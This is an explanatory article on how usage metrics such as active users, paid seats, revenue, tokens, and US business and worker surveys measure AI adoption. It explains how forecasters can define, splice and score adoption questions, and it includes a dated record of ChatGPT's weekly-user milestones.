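# Which usage metrics track AI adoption, and how to forecast with them

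## What AI adoption means and the numbers that stand in for it

AI adoption is the regular use of artificial intelligence by people or organisations. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the term has mostly referred to generative AI, systems that produce text, code or images on request. Governments and pollsters measure adoption with surveys. Companies that sell AI also publish figures on app downloads, active users, revenue, licences sold to employers and the volume of text their models process. In December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg story that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed. Forecasters rely on these figures because they are free and published often. None of them measures adoption directly, and some overstate it while others understate it.

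### From access to dependence

People and firms take up AI in four stages. Access means they could use it, for example because the app is on their phone or their employer has bought a licence. Trial means they have used it once or a few times. Regular use means they come back week after week, and this is the stage that counts as adoption. Dependence means they have rearranged their work around AI and would struggle without it. In the 2025 essay *AI metrics*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans pointed out that a company's "yes, we use AI" can mean very different things. The company may be rebuilding its invoice processing around a language model, or someone in marketing may occasionally make a mock-up with an image generator.

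Downloads measure the start of this path. Installing an app gives someone access to it, but they may never open it again. Downloads are also prone to launch spikes, which are jumps in use that follow a release or a burst of publicity and then partly fade.

Active users measure a later stage of adoption, though how much later depends on the company's definition. Weekly or monthly active users are the accounts or people that used a product at least once in the period. For its regional statistics, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts anyone who sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, so a first-time visitor counts the same as someone who works in ChatGPT all day. Meta's reported billion monthly users of Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, may reflect an even looser definition. In *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), the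 research group Epoch AI could not tell how many of them meant to use it and how many triggered it by accident. Retention, the share of new users still active after a stated time, helps separate trial from regular use. It should be read alongside a user count because, as Evans noted, loyalty can grow even while the user base shrinks.

A paid seat is a licence that an organisation buys for one worker. It records a decision by the employer and gives the worker access, whether or not the worker ever logs in. Seats also miss people who bring their own tools. In a US poll that Epoch AI ran with Blue Rose Research, 36% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job provided a chatbot. (Another 18% weren't sure.)

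Revenue is better evidence of commitment than a download, because somebody judged the product worth paying for. But it excludes everyone on a free plan and includes subscriptions people have forgotten about. AI companies often quote a run rate, or annualised revenue, which scales a short recent period up to a year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the usual method as multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. When a company sells through a partner, gross revenue includes the partner's share of the sale and net revenue excludes it.

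A token is the unit of text, image or sound data that a model reads or produces, often part of a word. A token total measures how much data models processed, but it doesn't show how far any user has got in adopting AI. A billion tokens could come from a million curious visitors or from one firm's software running overnight.

Dependence has no standard published metric. The closest evidence is of changed working habits. For example, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work to AI agents, run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

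### Breadth and depth

Breadth, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Depth, the intensive margin, is how much each of them uses it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8% of Korean workers use generative AI for work. This is a breadth figure, so it would be the same whether those workers used it for five minutes a week or five hours a day.

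The two can grow together. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses account records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations. The number of tokens it produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025. If the June total is 1, total output grew by about 6 and existing customers contributed about 3, so roughly half of the growth came from deeper use at firms already counted as adopters and the rest from firms that joined later.

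That calculation uses the firm as its unit, and using the worker instead can give a different result. If a bank that already has ChatGPT Enterprise opens it to another thousand employees, breadth among workers rises while breadth among firms stays the same. Chatterji and colleagues therefore track several measures, including weekly active users per employee and messages per active user. They find that larger firms are more likely to adopt but show less use per employee once they have. Anyone forecasting "business adoption" has to specify whether they are counting firms or workers.

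Depth of use can also change while the share of people using AI barely does. At OpenAI, where practically everyone presumably used AI already, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many, according to Johnston and colleagues. Industries can also rank differently on depth and adoption. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, manufacturing ranks first of eight industries for intensity of ChatGPT use but sixth for adoption.

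OpenAI uses "breadth" to mean the number of different tasks a single user has tried, which is closer to what economists call depth.

### Two identities

Total use of a model breaks down exactly into three factors:

total tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

This equation is true by definition. It is useful because companies often publish only the left-hand side. Here is an invented example for a chatbot over one year.

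| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 12 million | 1.2× |
| Requests per user per week | 10 | 25 | 2.5× |
| Tokens per request | 600 | 2,000 | 3.3× |
| Total tokens per week | 60 billion | 600 billion | 10× |

Tokens have risen tenfold and users by a fifth. Because the factors multiply, logarithms are a fair way to divide the growth among them. By that measure, new users account for about 8% of the growth, more frequent requests for 40%, and longer requests and answers for the remaining 52%. Someone who saw only the bottom row might report a huge rise in adoption, since a tenfold rise in users with no change in habits would produce the same token totals.

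Real figures can look much like the invented ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that token volume grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares this with a 2.5- to 3-fold rise in ChatGPT users, so tokens per user may have grown as much as 20-fold. Part of that growth could come from models giving longer answers rather than from people changing their behaviour.

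The middle factor can sometimes be calculated from published figures. Search Engine Journal's *What OpenAI research reveals about future of search* reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user. That average obscures the many light users. The AI Corner's *Benedict Evans*, a summary of Evans's later slides, reports that at least 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 prompts in 2025, or under three a day.

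Tokens per request depend heavily on which model people choose. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tend to produce longer responses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April and November 2026, requests per active business user rose 1.4 times, while requests to OpenAI's most capable reasoning models rose 3.5 times. Such a shift would increase total tokens even if the number of requests stayed the same.

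The identity for money is simpler:

revenue = paid units × price

A unit may be a consumer subscription, a seat, or a batch of tokens sold to software developers, and a company with several products adds up the results. Epoch AI used this to estimate where OpenAI's money came from. In July 2025 ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers. At $20 a month each, they were worth $8.4 billion a year, at least 70% of a total run rate of $12 billion. (It was "at least" because some subscribers paid $200.)

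Epoch AI treats revenue as a measure that combines breadth and depth. This works for tokens sold by volume, but less well for flat subscriptions, where a customer who triples their use pays the same as before. Price changes can also make revenue a misleading measure of use. If a company halves its price and sells twice as many tokens, use doubles but revenue stays the same.

### Evans's case against the popular metrics

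According to Evans, every platform shift has brought confusion over what to count. Early web companies boasted of "hits", which counted file transfers, so adding buttons to a page raised the count. Companies also choose whichever number makes them look best. For AI, Evans mainly criticizes the use of weekly active users as a measure, calling it "a pretty weak metric" because something a person opens once a week has probably not changed their life.

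*GenAI's adoption puzzle* (Evans, 2025) supports this argument with numbers. Between 5% and 15% of people then used generative AI daily, and at least twice as many knew how to use it but found a reason to only about once a week. Evans suggested that habits may take time to form, that the product may not be good enough yet, or that chatbots may suit only some people, while everyone else will use AI as a feature inside other software. In that last case, counting users would become nearly meaningless, much as nobody counts how often they use a database. In an August 2025 column, Evans added that token totals resemble a count of "bits sent" by YouTube, and that Google itself controls how many AI summaries appear in its search results.

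The daily test works well for a messaging app but seems too strict for some kinds of work. An accountant who uses AI to close the books every Friday may depend on it heavily. Still, the gap between daily and weekly use helps show how deeply people use AI, and a weekly count alone omits it.

Evans argues that all these measures come down to money and time. Money has proved the better measure. Time spent is available for some products; Epoch AI reports 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. But people may spend less time in a tool that saves them time, and Evans notes that Google succeeded by getting people off its site quickly. AI agents make time spent even less useful as a measure, because they work while the user does something else, and screen time would capture very little of that work. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual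 Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Evans is also wary of charts that compare how fast AI and earlier technologies spread. The first iPhone cost about $800 in today's money and the first Macintosh $7,850, whereas ChatGPT is a website that billions of people can open on devices and networks they already have. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and would have taken roughly eight if it had followed the trend of earlier household technologies. Some of that gap is surely because ChatGPT is free to start using. Opening a free account takes much less commitment than buying a phone, so the two counts begin at different stages between having access to a technology and depending on it. Evans still accepts such comparisons,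 and even thinks unfair ones are often the best kind, as long as the reader knows they are unfair.

### What makes a metric useful for forecasting

A signal is a published metric that a forecaster uses to predict adoption. The yardstick is the independent measure, such as a national survey, that will show whether the forecast was right. A good signal keeps the same definition over time, appears regularly, has a known link to the yardstick and changes before the yardstick does.

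The definition of a metric can easily change between reports. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reported that "frontier firms" used 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, and the later *Enterprise signals* put the gap at 8.3 times. These figures aren't comparable, because the first edition defined frontier firms as those at the 95th percentile of usage and measured tokens per worker, while the later one took the top 10% and measured tokens per active user. Under the later definition, the gap grew from 2.6 times in January 2026 to 8.3 times in June.

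Economists have long experience with the other requirements. *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators* (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012) explains how the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, picks data series that signal turning points in the economy in advance. A series needs an economic reason to move early, not just a record of doing so. The OECD prefers monthly series with broad coverage, few revisions and no breaks. It then sorts them by timing: leading series turn more than two months before the economy, coincident series turn within two months of it either way, and lagging series turn later.

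Most AI metrics appear to be coincident indicators. Active users and tokens record use as it happens, so they measure current adoption. They can still help a forecaster if they are published before the survey covering the same month, but they are little help in predicting next year. Seats seem more likely to lead adoption, at least in theory, because an employer buys licences before staff form habits. Similarly, a factory receives orders before it produces goods, and new orders are one of the OECD's standard early indicators. Downloads could lead for a similar reason if enough of the people who download the apps keep using them.

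Showing that any of them does lead is harder. The OECD can compare a candidate series with decades of peaks and troughs. But AI adoption has mostly risen, and two rising series will correlate closely whether or not one leads the other. A stricter check is whether growth in the signal speeds up or slows down before growth in the yardstick does, but four years of data contain few such changes.

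## Choosing what to forecast and how to score it

Measures of AI adoption in the United States differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, compared three surveys from the end of 2025. One found that 18% of firms used AI, another that 41% of workers did, and the third that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) used payment records and put adoption at 45% of businesses in November. A forecast that "most American businesses will use AI by the end of 2025" could have been scored as right or wrong, depending on which figure was used.

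### Six things to pin down

Two people will score a question about AI adoption the same way only if the question specifies whose use counts, what they must use, how often and where they must use it, the deadline, and the data source.

The detail most easily lost in headlines is whose use was measured. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) opens by stating that 57% of Americans have used AI tools. The number comes from a June 2025 Census Bureau household survey, in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. An adult who had never used AI would therefore be counted if anyone else in the household had used it in that period.

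"AI" can also mean a chatbot or a warehouse robot. The executives whose survey answers produced the 78% figure chose from seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. When Allen counted only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the figure dropped to 54%.

How often people use AI matters just as much. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a running collection of surveys, puts US individuals' use of generative AI at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of those users said they used it every week and only a quarter said every day, or roughly 56% of people weekly and 15% daily. If adoption means regular use, the weekly figure is the better target.

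Even "weekly" use is ambiguous. In the poll that Epoch AI ran with Blue Rose Research, 60% of men and 54% of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. But when the pollsters asked how often people used AI tools, only 38.9% of registered voters in November 2025 answered "once or twice a week" or more. Someone who tried a chatbot once in the past week isn't necessarily a weekly user, and asking about particular products may help people remember using them.

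A forecast also needs to state which countries it covers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That figure would be a poor guide to other countries. In the Stanford lab's newer results from seven countries, US firms report the highest adoption and firms in Mexico and South Africa the lowest.

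Sources can date the same survey results differently, which can make a forecast's outcome ambiguous. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a national rate of 19.8% "as of May 3", the day collection closed, but the firms were describing the two weeks to 19 April. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by a data consultancy, labels the same series by the period that firms describe, and its figure for 3 May is 19.5%. A bet that the rate would be at least 19.7% on 3 May would therefore have won by the Census Bureau's dating and lost by Kent Applied's.

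The question should specify the source table as well as the publisher, whether first-published or revised figures count, and what happens if the publisher changes the survey or misses a release. The main official US series has had both a survey change and a missed release since the autumn of 2025.

### Asking businesses

That series comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the closest thing the United States has to an official count of firms that use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), Census draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels. Every two weeks it sends the questionnaire to one panel of about 200,000, so each firm receives it every twelve weeks. The sample excludes farms, government bodies, religious organisations and businesses without employees. Firms answer yes,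 no or "do not know" when asked whether they used AI in the last two weeks. A second question covers their plans for the next six months.

Answering is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. Census added a longer set of AI questions, the AI supplement, from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% for that period, or about 117,000 businesses. Census weights the answers to correct for differences in response by state, industry and size. The weights can't correct for differences related to AI itself, for instance if firms that like digital tools are also more likely to fill in online forms.

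Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said they used AI. The share then rose to 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October. The latest figure Kent Applied lists is 25.0%, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026.

The share fluctuates from one survey to the next, partly by chance and partly because successive surveys go to different panels of firms. It fell from 18.9% in late January to 17.5% in early February and was back at 18.9% a month later. An average of six consecutive surveys includes every panel once. By that measure, the share rose from 17.9% in the first six surveys after November 2025 to 23.3% in the six that ended on 4 October 2026.

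Census also replaces the entire sample once a year, and the last sample year ended on 26 July 2026. The share had been rising by about half a percentage point a month until then, and rose by about one point a month over the next twelve weeks. Adoption may have sped up, or firms in the new sample may be somewhat more likely to use AI than those in the old one. A forecast that extends the recent trend should allow for both possibilities.

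The 78% figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs with academic economists. In November 2025 the survey asked senior executives which of the seven technologies their firms used and received 1,032 responses. The sample is skewed towards big employers, with firms of 250 or more staff making up 27% of it but only 0.9% of US firms. More than a third of executives said they used AI for up to an hour a week, and another 29% for one to five hours. In the four-country study, Yotzov and colleagues found that executives averaged 1.5 hours a week.

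### Asking people

The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly national survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, is the most detailed measure of generative AI use at work. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people read a short definition of generative AI that mentions ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, 40.7% of the workforce said yes, up 9.7 points in a year. The survey also found that 35.2% had used it at work at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. About half the population used it outside work.

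Newer surveys disagree about whether AI use at work is still rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updated its collection on 18 November 2026, notes that surveys by Bick and colleagues and by Gallup both show use still rising towards 50%. A third survey, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows a decline. All three nominally measure the same thing, so a question that refers to "surveys of US workers" without naming one could lead to a dispute over whether use rose or fell, as well as by how much.

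The Epoch AI and Blue Rose poll has a shorter record. Reweighted to match registered voters, the share using AI tools at least once or twice a week was 36.5% in June and July 2025, 37.0% in July and August, and 38.9% in November. Epoch AI called this essentially flat. The poll is a useful check on company user counts because it covers all the chatbots at once, but it has no fixed schedule, so a forecast that relies on it can be scored only if someone runs the poll again.

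### Counting payments

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, has a monthly AI index that measures the share of its business customers that pay for AI models, subscriptions, tokens or access for their own software. The data cover more than 85,000 firms. Ramp put the share at 55.9% for September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now includes the index in its public database. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) introduces it by claiming that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI. That overstates what the index can show, because it covers only Ramp's customers. The post also notes that the payment data omit free tools, AI features inside other software, and how intensively firms use what they buy.

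### Why the answers disagree

The largest differences come from what each source counts. If a town has 99 shops with five employees each and a hospital with 505, and only the hospital uses AI, adoption is 1% by firm and about 50% by employment. American employment is similarly concentrated. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they are the most likely to use AI. In the Census supplement, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and those firms had 32% of employees.

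Allen expected differences in the mix of firms to explain much of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. The supplement, which Census published a few weeks after Allen's note, allows a rough check. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The weighted figure is still more than 20 points below even the executives' narrower figure of 54% for language models, so firm size can't explain the whole gap.

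How respondents interpret the question is probably another part of the answer. Allen points out that Census first designed its question to capture significant uses of AI, and that firms may still read it that way. An executive given a list of seven technologies may tick one they would never have thought of when asked a general question about AI. Executives may also feel pressure to report some use because investors and boards now expect it. In ChatGPT's first years, they were probably under pressure not to report use, because many companies worried about security.

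Survey results also depend on who answers. Workers know whether they use AI themselves, but the person who fills in a form for the whole firm may not know what they do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, five points more than the share of firms that used it in a business function. It also found that some firms had adopted AI without any workers using it in their tasks. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Even if all of those firms had used it, the Census figure would have been about 28%, still far below Ramp's 45%.

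Surveys of workers and surveys of firms give different adoption rates even when both are accurate. The executives' survey counts everyone at an adopting firm, including those who never use the software, so Allen treats its figure as an upper limit on access to AI at work. This is also why the survey's 54% for language models is compatible with the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI.

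Different reference periods widen the spread a little further. Census asks about two weeks, the household survey asks about two months, and the main question in the Real-Time Population Survey sets no period. Narrowing that question to the previous week lowers the estimate by 5.5 points.

### When Census changed the question

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used ChatGPT to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", so the same bakery would now count as an adopter even if its use of AI hadn't changed.

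In *AI and Employment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) reports that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023, about 10% in late 2025, and about 18% after the question's wording changed. Nobody can say exactly how much of the last increase came from the new wording, because Census didn't test the two versions on random halves of the same panel. A government shutdown also stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November, leaving a gap between the two series.

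The safest treatment is to split the series and never compare across the break. Dror Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, charts the two wordings as separate lines for this reason, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, does the same for each size of firm. But splitting leaves a forecaster with two fewer years of history, and some will want to splice the series to estimate growth over a longer period. Splicing takes four steps.

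1. Find the last level under the old wording. Allen reports growth of 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from 5.7% to 9.6%.
2. Allow for real growth during the gap. Eight weeks at 68% a year would have taken 9.6% to about 10.4%.
3. Divide the first result under the new wording by that estimate: 17.3 ÷ 10.4 = 1.66.
4. Multiply the old figures by 1.66.

Adoption had slowed in the spring of 2025, so true growth over the gap may have been smaller. With no growth, the factor would be 17.3 ÷ 9.6, or 1.80. A third option is to add 6.9 points, the difference between 10.4% and 17.3%, to every old figure instead of multiplying.

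| Treatment | Sept 2023 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.7% | 9.6% | 23.8% | 148% |
| Multiply by 1.80 | 6.7% | 17.3% | 23.8% | 38% |
| Multiply by 1.66 | 6.2% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 49% |
| Add 6.9 points | 10.6% | 16.5% | 23.8% | 44% |

The spliced versions all put growth between 38% and 49%, a range narrow enough to be useful, whereas reading straight across the break would suggest that adoption had multiplied by two and a half in a year. Their estimates for 2023 differ widely, because multiplying preserves the old growth rates while adding preserves the old changes in percentage points, and there is no evidence showing which is right. A splice can therefore be used to estimate recent growth, but not how common AI was in the first year after ChatGPT.

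The national factor also fails for individual industries. Allen found that, at the break, measured adoption rose 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and 159% in manufacturing, from roughly 5% to 12%. Much of a manufacturer's AI use is presumably in its offices, which the old question didn't cover. The factor has a similar problem with firm size. Among companies with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages rose from around 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October.

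Census changed the question again less than a year later. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions alone. Since the collection that began on 19 October, Census has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The examples in the question, which used to include machine learning and voice recognition, now include generative tools for marketing and coding, and virtual agents for customer service.

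These changes could have opposite effects, since an unfamiliar name may put some firms off while familiar examples help others recognise what they do. The national series shows no obvious break so far. The share was 24.6% in the last survey under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0%. In health care it dropped from 27.6% to 24.6%, but chance could account for that, because EIG, a think tank, puts the standard errors of the survey's industry figures at about 1 to 3 points.

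IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of "do not know" answers has risen to 13.9%, though no one has established that the new name is the cause. Census keeps those answers in the denominator when it calculates percentages, so if confused users of AI move from "yes" to "do not know", measured adoption will fall while actual use stays the same. The survey will probably change again, since Census sought comments in September 2026 on another revision of its AI content, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

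### Surveys or payment records

Payment records avoid most of these problems. Nobody has to remember anything or decide what "AI" means, and a firm's payment to an AI company is recorded the same way whatever the government calls the technology. Ramp has made this argument against Census for some time. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the official survey's low figures to the survey's old question.

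The old Census question explains only a small part of the gap between the Ramp and Census figures, although it missed a good deal of use, as the jump in November 2025 showed. Ramp's figure was about 34 points higher in September 2025. It was still 28 points higher two months later, with the broader Census question in place, and 32 points higher by September 2026.

The known omissions in Ramp's data don't explain the gap either, because filling them would raise Ramp's figure even further above the Census result. Either a large number of firms are failing to report their AI use to Census, or Ramp's customers differ from other businesses. The second explanation seems likely to matter a lot, since a firm that has already moved its spending onto new financial software is probably more willing than most to buy a chatbot subscription.

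Payment is also a low bar for adoption, since one subscription makes the whole firm an adopter. Ramp reports that among firms paying for AI, the median firm spends $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend a median of more than $9,500. The headline index counts both kinds of firm equally.

The Census survey is better for scoring forecasts of the share of American businesses that use AI, despite its low response rate and changing questions, because it samples the population being forecast. Ramp's index can be used to score forecasts about Ramp's customers, but it is more useful as an early signal, since a change in what firms buy could show up there before it shows up in a survey. The index doesn't measure how fast adoption is growing among other businesses, though. Between November 2025 and September 2026, Ramp's share grew by about a quarter and the Census share by more than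 a third.

### Writing and scoring the question

A complete question about US firms might read: "What share of US employer businesses will answer yes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use in any business function, on average over the last six surveys with reference periods ending in 2027, using first-published national figures?" Naming reference periods solves the date problem, and averaging six surveys removes much of the noise.

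The question still needs a rule for changes in the survey's wording. One reasonable rule is to ignore a new name for AI. If the kinds of use that count change, the question would resolve on the average of the last six surveys under the old definition. If fewer than six surveys appear in the final twelve weeks, the average can use however many there are, with a minimum of three. Writing the rule down before anyone knows whom it will favour matters more than its exact terms.

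A question's threshold should be far enough from the likely results that noise doesn't decide the answer. "Will a single Census survey in February 2026 show at least 18%?" would have resolved no on the first survey of the month (17.5%) and yes on the second (18.2%). Asking for a number instead of a yes or no avoids this problem and gives credit for a near miss.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that the average will pass 30% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. For a numerical question, the forecaster can give a range that should contain the answer 80% of the time. A single result is little evidence of whether such ranges are well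 calibrated, but across twenty questions, about sixteen of the answers should fall inside their ranges.

| Forecast question | Yardstick | Latest value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of US firms use AI? | Census business survey, six-survey average | 24.1% (12 weeks to 1 Nov 2026) | About one firm in ten responded during the AI supplement; two rewordings |
| What share of the US labour force works at a firm that uses AI? | Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | 78% for any AI, 54% for language models (Nov 2025) | Small sample; executives may overstate use |
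| What share of US workers use generative AI in their jobs? | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% at all, 35% in the past week (Nov 2025) | Other worker surveys disagree on the recent trend |
| How many US workers use it every day? | Real-Time Population Survey, daily use | 12% (Nov 2025) | Counts days of use, not hours or tasks |
| What share of people in the US use generative AI at all? | A named survey in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab collection | 62% (May 2026) | Misses AI that people don't recognise as such |
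| What share of US voters use AI weekly? | Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research poll | 38.9% (Nov 2025) | No fixed schedule |
| What share of firms pay for AI? | Ramp index, for Ramp's customers only | 55.9% (Sept 2026) | Customers aren't a sample of US firms |

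## Reading counts of active users and paid seats

Three claims that OpenAI had passed a billion users appeared between May and August 2026, each based on a different count. The May claim used an outside firm's estimate of the ChatGPT app's monthly users. The July claim used OpenAI's total across all its products, with no period given. The August claim used ChatGPT's weekly users. A bet on when "ChatGPT reaches a billion users" could have paid out on any of the three dates.

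User counts are the most direct sign of breadth that AI companies publish, and paid seats are the workplace equivalent.

### Checks to make on any user count

The first thing to check is what someone has to do to count as a user. OpenAI's regional statistics count people who send a message. Meta gave a looser figure for Muse, an AI agent it launched in August 2026. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by October, which may include both daily users and people who never opened Muse again. Surveys can also count anyone who has tried a product. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* cites research in which 83% of AI users had tried ChatGPT at least once.

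A user count also depends on whether the company counts accounts or people. Someone with a work account and a personal one may appear as two users, while a couple who share a login may appear as one. Adding up the users of several products makes the problem worse. In the November 2025 poll by Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research, about 35% of registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini, Google's chatbot. Those shares add up to 59%, but only about 57% had used any AI tool, so some people must have used both. People who start using a new chatbot often keep using the old one. ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower on American ChatGPT users who installed the Claude app in early 2026. A month later, they were using ChatGPT only 5% less.

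Software can have accounts too. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that customers had registered nearly 40 million AI agents with Agent 365, its system for managing them. That is more than the number of people with a paid seat for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. Microsoft reports the two separately, but a vaguer count of "active accounts" could combine agents and people.

The period and products a count covers are easier to check, though news stories often omit them. Counts for "Copilot" are especially easy to misread because several products share the name. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and other office software, has about 30 million paid seats. GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers, has 50 million users. Microsoft also offers a Copilot for consumers.

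Finally, a count of active users may include people who didn't mean to use the AI. People nearly always open a chatbot app deliberately, but they might tap an assistant's icon in a messaging app by accident. The larger the messaging app, the more these accidental taps can add to the total.

### ChatGPT's weekly users since 2024

OpenAI occasionally announces ChatGPT's number of weekly active users, usually rounded to the nearest hundred million. Sources disagree about the dates of these announcements, which makes the figures harder to put in order.

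The sources disagree most about August 2025. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), a Korean news story, gives 500 million for August and 800 million for October. OpenAI's research put the total at 700 million in July. If the Korean figure for August were right, ChatGPT would have lost 200 million users in a month and gained 300 million in the next two. A straight line from 700 million in late July to 800 million in early October passes through about 750 million at the end of August. The best estimate for August is therefore between 700 million and 750 million, and ChatGPT probably reached Epoch AI's "nearly 800 million" a little later.

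Sources also disagree, though less, about the date of the next milestone. ICTbusiness dates the 900 million figure to December 2025, but eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement on 27 February 2026. The table uses the later date because a forecaster could not have known the number before then.

| Date | ChatGPT weekly users |
|---|---|
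| August 2024 | 200 million |
| January 2025 | Under 400 million |
| July 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| 27 February 2026 | 900 million |
| 31 August 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| 2 November 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| 2 December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |

The August 2026 entry comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post about advertising that mentions the weekly total in passing. OpenAI had announced a billion users a month earlier, but that figure doesn't belong in the series. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI's models had reached "more than one billion active users", with no indication of whether they were active weekly or monthly. According to CTV News's version of the story, the total also covered Codex and ChatGPT Work, a platform that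 connects to outside applications. ChatGPT's own weekly count was just short of a billion two days earlier, if the company data that PYMNTS cites are right.

Growth rates calculated over short intervals in this table are unreliable. Treating the figures from 31 August and 29 September as exact gives growth of 20% in a month, or almost ninefold over a year. But the August figure, "more than 1 billion", is a minimum, and ChatGPT may already have had 1.1 billion weekly users when OpenAI wrote that. A surge after a release may also have lifted the September figure.

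The autumn announcements could mislead in a different way. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the total at 1.2 billion on 2 November. The headline says that ChatGPT had added 200 million users in two months. Yet OpenAI had already given the same total on 29 September, as ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) shows. Whatever growth produced the 1.2 billion had happened by then. Someone who read only the November story might think ChatGPT was growing by 100 million users a month in October, when the published figures show no increase at all between late September and early November. (Rounding could hide one, since "1.2 billion" might mean anything from 1.15 to 1.25 billion.)

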